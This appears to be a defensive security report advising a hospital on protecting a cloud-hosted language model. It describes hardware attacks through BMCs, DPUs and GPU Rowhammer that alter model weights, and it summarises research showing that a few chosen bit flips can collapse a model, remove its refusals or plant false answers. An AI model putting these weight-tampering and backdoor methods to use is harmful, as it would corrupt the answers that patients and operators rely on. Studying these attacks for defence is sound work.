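On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on attacks of this kind. The report, as quoted by Geller, states that software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and connected devices all control the state of a running model. It warns that a small change "could bias the model toward weakening certificate validation", which would make the code it writes easier to attack. The passage presents this as a possible result, not a measured one. Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), says that NVIDIA partnered with the company on the demonstration.

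The published details of the altered answers come from a CNN story, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), which Scripps News also carried. Eclypsium's researchers attacked an NVIDIA computing platform and remotely tampered with a model's weights, which greatly increased the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a user asked the model on the tampered hardware for medical advice about chest pain and received advice to stay at home instead of going to the hospital.

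According to Scripps News, the attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to a DPU or a BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and modify code and data in the machine's memory. The researchers say this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. They say states such as China, Russia and the US are capable of a targeted attack using these methods, and that the same approach could work on other manufacturers' hardware.

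The timing is plausible. At 10 GB per second, which a modern card's connection to its server can handle, a DPU could read all 140 GB of the hospital's weights in 14 seconds. But the minute probably doesn't include preparation. Someone who wants to change one answer without ruining the others must first work out which weights to alter, which may take days on another machine.

CNN does not name the model, the exact platform or the protections that were off. It also does not report how often the attack succeeded or how much the changes affected other answers. The two examples therefore show that an attacker with this access can steer a model on a chosen subject, but not how reliably. The most important missing detail for the hospital is which protections were off, because that determines whether the attack would work on a properly configured server.

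An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know about. The spokesperson added that strong memory access protections, apparently a reference to the IOMMU, can block the attack path. Eclypsium answered that how well such controls work depends on how operators configure and use them, which is compatible with NVIDIA's statement. However, "hypothetical" doesn't fit Eclypsium's account, which says it carried out the attack with NVIDIA as a partner.

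CNN also mentions a security platform, apparently the Open Agent Safety Platform, that NVIDIA announced in September to guard against hardware attacks and restrain AI agents. According to the Associated Press's *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), it limits what agents may do and monitors them with a program that runs on a chip. The hospital shouldn't assume that limits on agents also restrict a DPU's access to memory.

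Two outside experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and that he saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology called the method "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure" and said solutions had to start much deeper in the system. CNN does not say whether either expert repeated the experiment.

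Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers. It says that leading AI cloud providers use the platform. Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a programme for start-ups, and NVIDIA sells the hardware in question. FitzPatrick and Rizzo's views therefore carry extra weight, and both treat the attack as a known type applied to a new target.

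### Flaws in the controllers

Eclypsium's attack requires access to a controller, and there is good evidence that attackers can get it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team attacked a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI). Without the source code, the team found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine of them.

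Some of these flaws gave the team access to the BMC. The BMC took slightly longer to reject a username whose first letters were correct, so the researchers could work out valid usernames by timing its responses. A weakness known since 2013 then let them obtain a scrambled version of the password and try to guess the original offline. Another flaw let them run their own code during a login attempt, before the BMC had checked who they were.

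The researchers then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up settings and get a command line on its operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on that machine. They also confirmed in a test that an attacker could turn Secure Boot off through the BMC, which could write directly to the chip that stores the server's firmware settings. The server's disk was unencrypted, so an attacker in the same position could have replaced any weight file or prompt on it. The researchers do not describe trying to alter a model.

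AMI has since patched the flaws. But attackers have exploited at least one other flaw in its firmware, CVE-2024-54085, which lets someone bypass the BMC's login remotely. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and according to Cybersecurity News, CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on that list. The listing does not establish what the attackers did with the servers.

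Binarly, which sells firmware security tools, later announced details of two more flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, in BMCs made by the server manufacturer Supermicro. They let an attacker install malicious firmware that is difficult to remove. In the summer of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several other BMC vulnerabilities, which Scripps News describes as a way into the kind of system that Eclypsium attacked. Scripps News doesn't name the affected products, so the hospital would have to ask the cloud company whether its servers are affected.

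DPUs have had less public scrutiny. At CanSecWest 2026, Lyakhov and Michael presented a way around Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*. They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, a malicious program that starts before the card's operating system and can control it. They then launched a DMA attack from the DPU against its host. Lyakhov works at Eclypsium, so the talk isn't independent support for the October demonstration. It is unclear from the abstract whether the host's IOMMU was on.

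No public report appears to describe an intruder altering a model's weights or prompt through a BMC or DPU. The evidence consists of laboratory attacks, flaws in deployed products, and confirmed exploitation of one BMC flaw for unknown purposes. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, since NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

### Isolating the management network

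NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on an isolated management network and never expose them to the internet. This blocks most outsiders at the first step and helps even against undiscovered flaws. The cloud company should let administrators into that network only through a dedicated machine that requires a second login factor.

A simple mistake can undo the isolation. On some servers, the BMC can share an ordinary network port, and may switch to it automatically if no cable is plugged into the management port. The BMC then appears on a network where administrators don't expect it. The cloud company can find these BMCs by regularly scanning its customer networks and internet addresses.

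Some operators of AI servers leave management software exposed. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, with an NVIDIA monitoring tool open to the internet without a login. The tool reports GPU activity and is not a BMC, and the flaw Lava found could crash the tool but wasn't reported to change a model. Still, operators who expose one management service by accident could do the same with another. Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda blamed the speed at which cloud companies are adding GPUs.

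An attacker can also get around the isolation from inside a server. A BMC usually has an internal connection to the server it manages, for exchanging information such as temperatures and settings. CVE-2024-54085 involved one such connection, the Redfish Host Interface. A customer who rents a whole machine normally has administrator rights on it and may be able to attack the BMC this way without going through the management network. If the attack succeeds, the customer can use the BMC's network port to try to attack the BMCs of other customers' servers, possibly including the hospital's.

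The cloud company should therefore block traffic between BMCs and let each one communicate only with the management system. It can also turn off the internal connection where nobody needs it. But the management system must be able to reach every BMC, so an intruder who takes it over gets all of them. That system needs at least as much protection as the GPU servers.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes much stricter separation for models that the most capable states might attack. Its design divides a data centre into tightly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Unlike RAND's earlier security levels, which cover only theft, this design also aims to protect the integrity of the weights. Its drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centres for national security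 and emergency response, but a hospital whose staff need to update a prompt on the day of a drug recall would find them hard to use.

### Updating and checking firmware

Isolation gives operators time to install updates, but controller updates pass through several companies before they reach a server. AMI writes firmware that many server makers build into their own products. After AMI fixes a flaw, each maker has to adapt and release the fix, and the cloud company then has to install it. NVIDIA published its own notices about the AMI flaws without waiting for AMI's, so that its customers could act sooner. CISA listed CVE-2024-54085 as exploited about three months after its disclosure, so a company that updates firmware once a year could have left its servers open to a known attack for most of that year.

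Updating a controller can also interrupt the service, so operators may postpone the update. The hospital can reduce this problem by running its model on at least two servers, so the cloud company can update one while the other answers requests. It should also ask for an update deadline in the contract, such as two weeks for a flaw that attackers are known to exploit.

A firmware update has to carry the maker's signature, which the controller checks before accepting the update. Otherwise, an intruder could use the update process to install their own version. The Supermicro flaws let attackers install malicious firmware images despite this check. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, warns that "a small mistake in validation logic" can give an attacker a lasting hold on a machine. An intruder may also install an old version that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. To prevent this,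 the controller should refuse any version older than a set minimum.

Secure Boot on the DPU repeats the check each time the card starts. Code built into the chip verifies the first piece of start-up software, which verifies the next, and so on up to the card's operating system. A bootkit should fail this check because it has no valid signature. Lyakhov and Michael's bypass shows that a flaw in one of these stages can let an attacker run unapproved software, so the cloud company has to turn on Secure Boot and keep the DPU's start-up software updated. Secure Boot also doesn't stop an intruder from taking over approved software after the card has started.

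The server needs its own Secure Boot, with a password on the firmware settings. NVIDIA notes that without that password, someone who controls the BMC can turn Secure Boot off. The password might not have stopped the team's other method, in which the BMC wrote directly to the settings chip. The server's maker has to block this method, for example by preventing the BMC from writing to the parts of the chip that hold security settings.

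An intruder who controls the BMC can start the server with different software to get at the weight files. Disk encryption helps against this if the server releases the decryption key only after starting with the expected software and settings. If it releases the key at every start, the intruder can read and change the files as easily as if they were unencrypted.

### Configuring the IOMMU

If an attacker controls the DPU despite these measures, the IOMMU is the main barrier between them and the server's memory. Each time a device tries to read or write an address, the IOMMU looks up the address in that device's table. If the table permits the access, the IOMMU passes the request on to the right place in memory. Otherwise, it blocks the request and can report it to the operating system.

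Suppose the hospital's server has 1 TB of host memory, and its DPU needs 1 GB for network traffic. A hijacked DPU could reach about a thousandth of the memory under strict IOMMU settings, but nearly all of it with the IOMMU off, including the serving program's code and any weights not yet copied to the GPU.

An administrator who sees that the IOMMU is on might assume that these restrictions apply, but several common settings weaken them:

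- In passthrough mode, the IOMMU is on but lets selected devices reach all of the host's memory. Operators use this mode to avoid the delay of looking up addresses.
- Under deferred invalidation, the operating system waits a short time before cancelling a device's permission to use a piece of memory. If a program starts using that memory for something else in the meantime, the device can still change it.
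- Direct traffic between devices may not pass through the IOMMU at all. Operators often allow it so that network cards can send data straight to GPUs, and it could give a hijacked DPU a way to reach the weights in GPU memory.
- Protection may start late. The operating system sets up the tables, so a device that is already running may have free access to memory while the server starts, unless the server's firmware turns on protection earlier.

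Strict settings can slow fast network transfers, and forcing traffic between network cards and GPUs through the IOMMU can slow a model that runs across several machines. The hospital's 140 GB model fits in a single server, on two 80 GB GPUs with little room to spare or more comfortably on four. It therefore doesn't need direct transfers between the DPU and the GPUs, and the cloud company can turn them off with little effect on performance. A company that splits a much larger model across dozens of servers would have a harder choice, because the same restrictions could slow its model.

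The cloud company should also test the result. On a spare server with the same settings, its engineers can have the DPU try to read a harmless marker in memory it should not be able to reach, then confirm that the IOMMU blocked and reported the attempt. They should repeat the test after every major update, because a new operating system or firmware version may change the settings.

Even a perfectly configured IOMMU has to let the DPU handle the data that the server routes through it. If the hospital's weight files arrive over the network, a hijacked DPU can change them before they reach the server's memory, and it can do the same to an unencrypted prompt. TLS protects the prompt if the server, not the card, decrypts the traffic. Hash checks protect the weights if the loading program first copies the files into memory that the DPU can't access and then checks that copy.

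The IOMMU also depends on the operating system, which fills in its tables. An intruder who uses the BMC to take over the operating system can grant the DPU any access, though by then they no longer need the DPU's access. Some attacks that start elsewhere also get past the IOMMU when it is on, such as GPUBreach, which begins with bit flips in GPU memory.

### Checking rented machines between customers

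When the hospital rents a whole server, another customer may have controlled the same hardware the day before. The cloud company normally erases the disks and installs a fresh operating system, but neither step replaces the firmware in the BMC or DPU. In 2019, Eclypsium found that changes to a BMC could persist from one customer to the next, and named the problem Cloudborne. Binarly also warns that malicious firmware can survive the standard steps for preparing a server for a new customer.

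A previous customer could leave altered firmware on many servers without knowing who will use them next, then wait to see which ones later run a valuable model. Renting whole machines removes the danger from customers sharing a server at the same time, but it increases the danger from previous customers because each one gets far more control over the hardware.

Before the hospital gets a server, the cloud company should therefore reinstall the firmware of the BMC, the DPU and the other devices from trusted copies, remove any accounts the last customer created, and restore the security settings, including the IOMMU's. It must then verify the result. Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware, says that doing this between jobs on shared machines is one of the difficulties of securing large computing centres.

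An infected BMC can fake an update by keeping the malicious firmware and reporting the new version number, so the cloud company can't rely on the version number for this check. It needs evidence from something the BMC doesn't control, such as a separate security chip that measures the firmware as the server starts and signs the result. This is a form of attestation. If older servers lack such a chip, technicians may have to read the firmware directly from the board, which is too slow to do for every new customer.

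The process takes a server out of service between customers. If it takes 30 minutes and the server rents for $30 an hour, the cloud company loses $15 in rent each time the customer changes. That loss is small when a customer stays for months, but a company that rents servers by the hour would lose a large part of its income and may be tempted to check only a sample of its servers.

The hospital can't inspect the controllers itself, so it has to put these requirements in the contract. It should ask for each server's signed firmware measurements at handover and the list of approved values to compare them with. It can also ask whether the cloud company follows NIST SP 800-234, which the US standards agency published in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity News, the document adapts 60 existing security controls to high-performance computing systems that support AI work. If the company can't provide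 the measurements, the hospital could keep the same servers for as long as possible, which at least reduces the number of strangers who have controlled them.

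## Preventing bit flips in GPU memory

Many cloud companies rent shares of a single GPU to different customers, so one customer's program may use the same memory chips as another's model. The driver normally keeps the two apart, but Rowhammer bypasses this separation by changing data in memory that the attacking program never writes to.

The hospital could end up running its model on a shared GPU if it tried to save money. The full model needs at least two data-centre GPUs, but the 35 GB 4-bit copy would fit on one RTX A6000. This NVIDIA workstation card has 48 GB of GDDR6, and some cloud companies rent it out. Researchers have demonstrated most GPU Rowhammer attacks on this card.

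### Why reading one row can change another

A DRAM chip stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. The cells leak, so the memory regularly refreshes every row to restore its charge. To read anything, the chip has to open a whole row, and each opening makes cells in nearby rows leak a little more. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

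The attacker's first problem is therefore opening rows fast enough to flip a bit before the next refresh. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured a minimum of about 12,300 openings on an A6000, within a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. GDDR6 also has a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many decoy rows to exceed that limit, which leaves less time to open the rows that cause the flip.

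The attacker also has to know which addresses are in neighbouring rows. NVIDIA doesn't publish this layout, and its GPUs hide the physical addresses even from administrators. Researchers have worked it out by timing memory accesses, because switching between rows in the same bank causes a small delay.

Finally, the victim's data has to be on a weak cell. The attacker can't move a weak cell, but they can search for one in their own share of the memory, then release the piece that contains it just before the victim's program allocates memory. This lets them influence which part of the victim's data is stored there.

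Researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014, but for years GPUs seemed a poor target. Reading from GPU memory can take four times as long as reading from a processor's main memory, and GDDR6 refreshes its rows more often. GPU memory is also hard to study because, as Lin and colleagues note on the project's website, the chips are soldered to the card, so testing many of them means buying many expensive GPUs.

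The researchers overcame the slow reads by running many of them in parallel, which GPUs do well. This gave them close to 500,000 openings per refresh period, but so many went to decoys that each row in the attack received only about 16,000, not far above the minimum of 12,300. That narrow margin helps explain why GPUHammer changed so few bits.

### GPUHammer's damage to image classifiers

GPUHammer, which the University of Toronto team presented at USENIX Security 2025, was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers attacked four of the about 384 memory banks on an A6000, roughly 1% of its memory, and found eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four.

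The researchers assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, which is called time-slicing. A typical turn lasts 250 milliseconds, long enough for several rounds of hammering, and each program's data can stay in memory while the other runs. They also assumed ECC was off and the victim used RAPIDS, a memory manager that immediately reuses released memory. They did not test the attack with the GPU's standard memory allocator, which waits longer before reusing memory.

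The researchers tried four of the flips on each of five image-recognition models with FP16 weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. For each flip, they made 50 attempts, moving the model slightly in memory each time so that a different weight was on the weak cell, and reported the largest drop in accuracy. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. Each reduced the average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, and for one of them eight attempts were usually enough. The other two flips hit the mantissa and barely changed the accuracy.

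Lin and colleagues showed that a co-tenant can ruin a model by flipping one bit. They did not control which wrong answers the model gave or test a language model. The attack also failed on weights stored in 32 bits, because none of the flips they found would land on the top exponent bit in that format.

### Page tables and access to all GPU memory

Three attacks presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026 use bit flips to gain much more control. A program on a GPU has its own set of addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations by looking them up in a page table. The table has an entry for each block of memory, called a page, and the driver makes sure that a program's entries lead only to pages it may use. Page tables therefore keep co-tenants out of each other's memory, but the GPU stores them in memory that Rowhammer can alter.

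The attacker arranges for one of their own page-table entries to be stored on a weak memory cell. A bit flip there can make the entry point to a different page. If that page contains another part of the attacker's page table, their program can change its own entries to point anywhere in GPU memory. It can then access that memory with ordinary reads and writes, without further use of Rowhammer.

A co-tenant who controls the page tables can set any number of weights in the hospital's model to exact values, just as if they had replaced the weight file, whereas GPUHammer only lets them damage whichever weight lands on a weak cell. They could use this control to install a backdoor they had prepared on their own copy of the model.

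In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) also used this access to attack a model without changing its weights. They changed a single branch instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that does the model's arithmetic. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. A check that compared only the weights in GPU memory with a trusted copy would have found nothing wrong.

An attacker who can write to the GPU's page tables can also take control of the host computer. Each page-table entry records whether its page is in GPU memory or host memory, so the attacker can point an entry at host memory and use the GPU to read or change it by direct memory access (DMA). GDDRHammer, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, and GeForge gained control of the host this way, but only with the IOMMU off.

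GPUBreach works even when the IOMMU is enabled. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some host memory that the driver uses, and the attack corrupts the driver's data there. Bugs in the driver then let the attacker write elsewhere in the host's memory and gain full administrator rights.

The table also includes GPUThor, a later attack that Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) developed at Toronto. The figures for flips per gigabyte come from their paper, *GPUThor*, and are based on each team's published results.

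| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips found | IOMMU | Final access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks, or 16 per GB | Not relevant | Single bits of a co-tenant's data |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 per GB | Off | All GPU memory and host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 on the 3060; 202 on the A6000, or 18 per GB | Off | All GPU memory and control of the host |
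| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 per GB | On | All GPU memory and control of the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 72,000 to 377,000 per GB | On; off for one version | All GPU memory and control of the host, even with ECC on the A6000 |

The GeForge team found 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, although secondary accounts disagree about who found them. In the slides for *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues claim more than 1,100 flips on that card, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) and Tom's Hardware attribute the exact figure to GeForge. Such totals are a poor way to compare attacks because each team searched a different amount of memory. On the A6000, GeForge found 202 flips and GPUHammer found eight, but the two attacks found almost the same number per gigabyte.

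The IOMMU column concerns only the host, because the IOMMU doesn't control the GPU's access to its own memory. Turning on the IOMMU would have protected the hospital's server from GDDRHammer and GeForge, but the weights on the GPU would still have been exposed.

All five attacks are laboratory demonstrations. There appears to be no public report of anyone using Rowhammer to tamper with a deployed model on a GPU.

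### What error correction can and cannot do

ECC stores extra check bits with the data. NVIDIA has not published the details, but Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 stores one byte of check bits for each group of 16 bytes, which can hold eight 16-bit weights. The GPU uses the check bits to correct one flipped bit in a group and to detect two.

Codes of this kind work by making valid patterns of bits very different from one another. In the textbook version, any two valid patterns differ in at least four places, so the number of flips determines the result:

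- One flip leaves the data one step from the correct pattern and at least three from any other, so the GPU can safely restore it.
- Two flips can leave the data equally far from several valid patterns. The GPU knows that something is wrong but not which bits to change.
- Three flips can leave the data one step from a wrong pattern. The GPU then "corrects" a fourth bit and reports success.

ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they produced so few flips that two would rarely fall in the same group. GPUThor produces far more. Its developers found that the GPU was merging many of their repeated reads of a row, and that GDDR6's built-in defence acts less often than earlier work had assumed. They adjusted the attack to account for both and opened the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had. With ECC off, GPUThor took over a computer through its A6000 in about one minute, compared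 with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

Attacks on four banks of each of four cards, with ECC off, produced 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. In a later test with ECC on, the A6000 detected 94 errors that it could not correct and silently "corrected" another to the wrong value.

Silent and detected errors both let the attacker take over the host. The silent error was more useful because nothing crashed and it worked with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU shuts down every program, but this takes about 10 milliseconds. In that time, the attacker's program could use the corrupted page-table entry to change host memory and gain administrator rights, though only with the IOMMU off.

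The GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000. The other three cards were rented cloud GPUs, and the provider did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the takeover worked with ECC enabled on all four cards.

ECC is still worth using. It stops the four earlier attacks, and it made GPUThor much slower on the A6000. With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable flips and then less than two minutes for the attack itself. They had the GPU to themselves, so an attacker who shared it with the hospital would probably need longer.

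An attacker who fails to take control can still cause outages. With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one requires a reset. Using an earlier estimate of cloud server recovery time, the researchers calculate about 5.5 hours of downtime a day. That would be a serious failure for the hospital, but at least staff would notice it.

ECC also slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests on the A6000. Its check bits use 6.25% of the card's memory, or 3 GB out of 48. The hospital's 4-bit model would still fit, but the lost 3 GB could have held the KV cache for about 9,000 tokens.

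No complete public list shows which cloud companies turn ECC on. Lin and colleagues found two providers, which they don't name, that offered A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default. This is a weakness in live systems, but it doesn't show that anyone exploited it. *GPUHammer* reports that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn ECC off on their GPUs. The hospital should therefore check the setting on every GPU it rents and refuse any card that doesn't let it enable ECC. A desktop card such as the RTX 3060 would be unsuitable, because the researchers quoted by The Hacker News say that ECC is unavailable on desktop and laptop GPUs and that they know of no other defence for them.

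### What researchers know about HBM

The published attacks on GDDR6 workstation cards do not show that the hospital's full model is at risk on data-centre GPUs. Lin and colleagues tried GPUHammer on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory, and found no bit flips. The Toronto group found none on an A30, which has HBM2, even with the much stronger GPUThor.

HBM is not immune to Rowhammer, however. The GPUHammer paper cites experiments by other researchers that produced flips in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 openings, using special test equipment. The A100 may need more openings than GPUHammer could manage, or its built-in defence may work differently. Its memory chips also have their own error correction, called on-die ECC, which could have hidden single flips in GPUHammer's tests.

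The evidence for newer data-centre GPUs is weaker still. Neither Toronto paper reports testing the H100, which uses HBM3. In *GPU Memory Exploits*, the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say that the A100 and H100 are not currently affected, because on-die ECC probably masks single flips. They add that future attacks that cause several flips might get past it.

The GPUThor paper argues that the A100's error correction has the same basic limits as the A6000's, so three flips in one group could get past it. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can produce those flips on an A100. The Next Web mentions a report that GPUThor's takeover could still work on the A100, which is a broader claim than the paper makes.

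Results also vary among cards with the same type of memory. GPUThor produced no flips on several other GDDR6 cards, including NVIDIA's A10, L4 and L40, or on the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X. The researchers searched only 1 GB on each card, and they say a more sophisticated attack might succeed. These results give the hospital a reason to prefer a card on which the attacks have failed, but not to turn off its other defences.

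### Keeping other people's programs off the GPU

All of these attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU, which an ordinary chat message doesn't let them do. The hospital can therefore remove most potential attackers by not sharing the card. It would give up little by doing so, because the 4-bit model would fill about three-quarters of an A6000 and leave little room for another customer. An operator with a small model would lose more, because they would have to pay for a whole card and leave much of it unused.

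Some data-centre GPUs support Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides the memory so that no two customers have data in the same bank. According to the GPUHammer paper, this prevents that attack on a co-tenant's data, and so does NVIDIA's confidential computing, which gives each customer at least one whole GPU. The researchers did not test attacks on either arrangement. If the hospital has to share a GPU, it should choose MIG over time-slicing, which can put the attacker's rows right next to the hospital's weights.

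A private GPU still doesn't protect the hospital from its own software. GPUBreach gives any program that can run code on the GPU a way to take over the host. If a researcher tries out an unknown model on the inference server and the model comes with malicious Python code, that code would start with an ordinary user's permissions but could gain an administrator's. The hospital should therefore run experiments, and any AI agent that can execute code, on a different machine from the one that serves patients.

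### Driver updates and newer memory

A driver update could make bit flips harder to exploit, though it cannot stop memory cells from leaking charge. NVIDIA's driver tends to put large blocks of memory in the same physical locations each time, so an attacker can reuse what they have learned about the layout. Lin and colleagues suggest randomising these locations, though this might slow programs down. If the driver waited longer before reusing released memory, an attacker would find it harder to place the victim's data on a weak cell, but memory use would increase.

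Another possible fix is to always keep page tables in a separate region of memory. GPUBreach found that the driver first stores them far from users' data, but mixes the two once that area is full. The paper explains that its attack could not work without this mixing. NVIDIA could also repair the driver bugs that the attack uses to get past the IOMMU. That would protect the host from this route but would not prevent the attacker from changing weights on the GPU.

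NVIDIA has responded mostly with advice on settings. After GPUHammer, it issued a notice recommending that users turn on ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. When the Toronto group told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, the company said it might update that notice. The researchers also told Google, which paid them a $600 reward.

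After researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026, the company issued broader advice in a notice that The Next Web dates to 21 August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among research institutions, summarises the notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, reviewing who shares each GPU, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

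Monitoring error counts has limits too. The researchers found that the A6000's count of corrected errors largely stops increasing after a few thousand, and that the silent error was counted as a successful correction. A sudden rise is still a useful warning, but a low or steady count doesn't prove that the memory is intact.

A lasting fix requires hardware changes. Memory makers could add counters that record how often each row opens, so the memory can refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The specification for DDR5, a type of main memory, already includes this method, but the researchers say GDDR6 would need a redesign to use it. GPU makers could also adopt error correction that handles more flips per group of bits, but this would take up more memory and reduce speed further.

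Newer GPU memory, including the HBM3 in the H100 and the GDDR7 in the RTX 5090 desktop card, has on-die ECC. On-die ECC should make attacks harder, but the Phoenix attack has already defeated it in DDR5. Owners of the affected workstation cards can't replace the soldered memory chips. According to The Next Web, the Toronto group planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026. If the hospital chooses an A6000 to save money, it should therefore rent the whole card, turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and run only the model it has checked.

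## Judging what a few changed bits can do to a language model

If an attacker who shares the hospital's A6000 flips a few bits in the memory that holds the hospital's model but can't gain control of the page tables, the effect depends on which weights those bits belong to. Researchers have reported that one well-chosen flip can ruin a language model and that 25 or fewer can remove its refusals. All of this evidence comes from laboratories, and most of the experiments on language models changed the bits in software. No public report appears to describe a bit-flip attack on a deployed language model.

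### Estimating which weights matter

The hospital's 4-bit copy contains about 280 billion bits, far too many to test one by one. Attackers therefore borrow a calculation from training. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a wanted output. An attacker who wants to ruin the model looks for flips that raise its ordinary loss. An attacker who wants a particular answer defines a loss that falls as that answer becomes more likely, and looks for flips that lower it. For a single weight, the estimate is:

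change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight increases slightly and all the others stay the same. Software can calculate the gradients of all the weights together. The change in a weight is its value after the bit flip minus its value before.

If an FP16 weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.02, flipping the sign bit changes the weight by −1, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.02. Flipping the top exponent bit instead changes the weight to 32,768, and the predicted loss rises by about 655, though a model that guesses at random among 128,000 tokens has a loss of only about 12. The second prediction fails because the gradient is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, and the slope can change completely over such a distance. The first prediction is also rough, because a change of −1 is large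 for most weights.

Researchers therefore use the formula only to shortlist flips, then try each one on a copy of the model. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) multiplies the size of each weight's gradient by the largest change one flip can make without taking the weight outside its layer's normal range. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, the exponent flip above doesn't qualify, but the sign flip to −0.5 does. The search sorts each layer's weights by gradient and skips the rest of the layer once no remaining weight could reach the top 100. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the number of weights to score from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

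The range rule matters in practice. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), a later paper by the same team, also tested ranking weights by gradient alone. On all three of the paper's models, the first flip pushed the calculation out of range and stopped the program with an error.

Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) found in *PrisonBreak* that two bit flips that each help the attacker may not help when combined, because the first changes how the model responds to the second. They therefore chose one flip, applied it to their copy of the model and repeated the whole search for the next. Finding 25 flips in a model with seven billion weights took about nine days on one GPU.

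### What chosen flips have done

The easiest result to produce is collapse, where the model stops giving usable answers. After SBFA flipped a single bit in each, all seven BF16 models scored zero on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test where random guessing would score about 25%. The hospital's staff would notice such a failure immediately. Each result is the best of three runs and rests on only 100 test questions. However, the researchers found 38 different flips in Qwen3-8B that each pushed the MMLU score below chance, so the attack doesn't depend on one uniquely fragile bit.

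In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) caused similar collapses without calculating gradients. They looked for the layer that most changes the spread of the numbers passing through it, then for large weights in that layer that receive large inputs. They describe an attacker who plans the attack on a public model with the same architecture and never sees the victim's weights or data. But their experiments varied the test questions and apparently not the weights, so it is unclear whether the same flips would work on a model that its owner had trained further. When they let the attacker see the test questions, two flips also made LLaMA2-7B choose answer C, a much cruder effect than planting a particular falsehood in the answer to one question.

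TFL does plant specific falsehoods. Three bit flips made the BF16 version of Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. The search rejected flips that did too much harm to unrelated answers. Making the same model give the absurd answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and did more damage than the plausible errors. An attacker might therefore find it easier to make the hospital's model confuse two similar drugs than to make it name an invented one, though the researchers tested only these two questions.

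TFL's side effects are harder to judge because the paper reports test scores only after the attack, but one comparison suggests they are considerable. After TFL, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 36% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. The same model scored 61% after 50 bit flips chosen by PrisonBreak's method, so its score before TFL must have been much higher than 36%.

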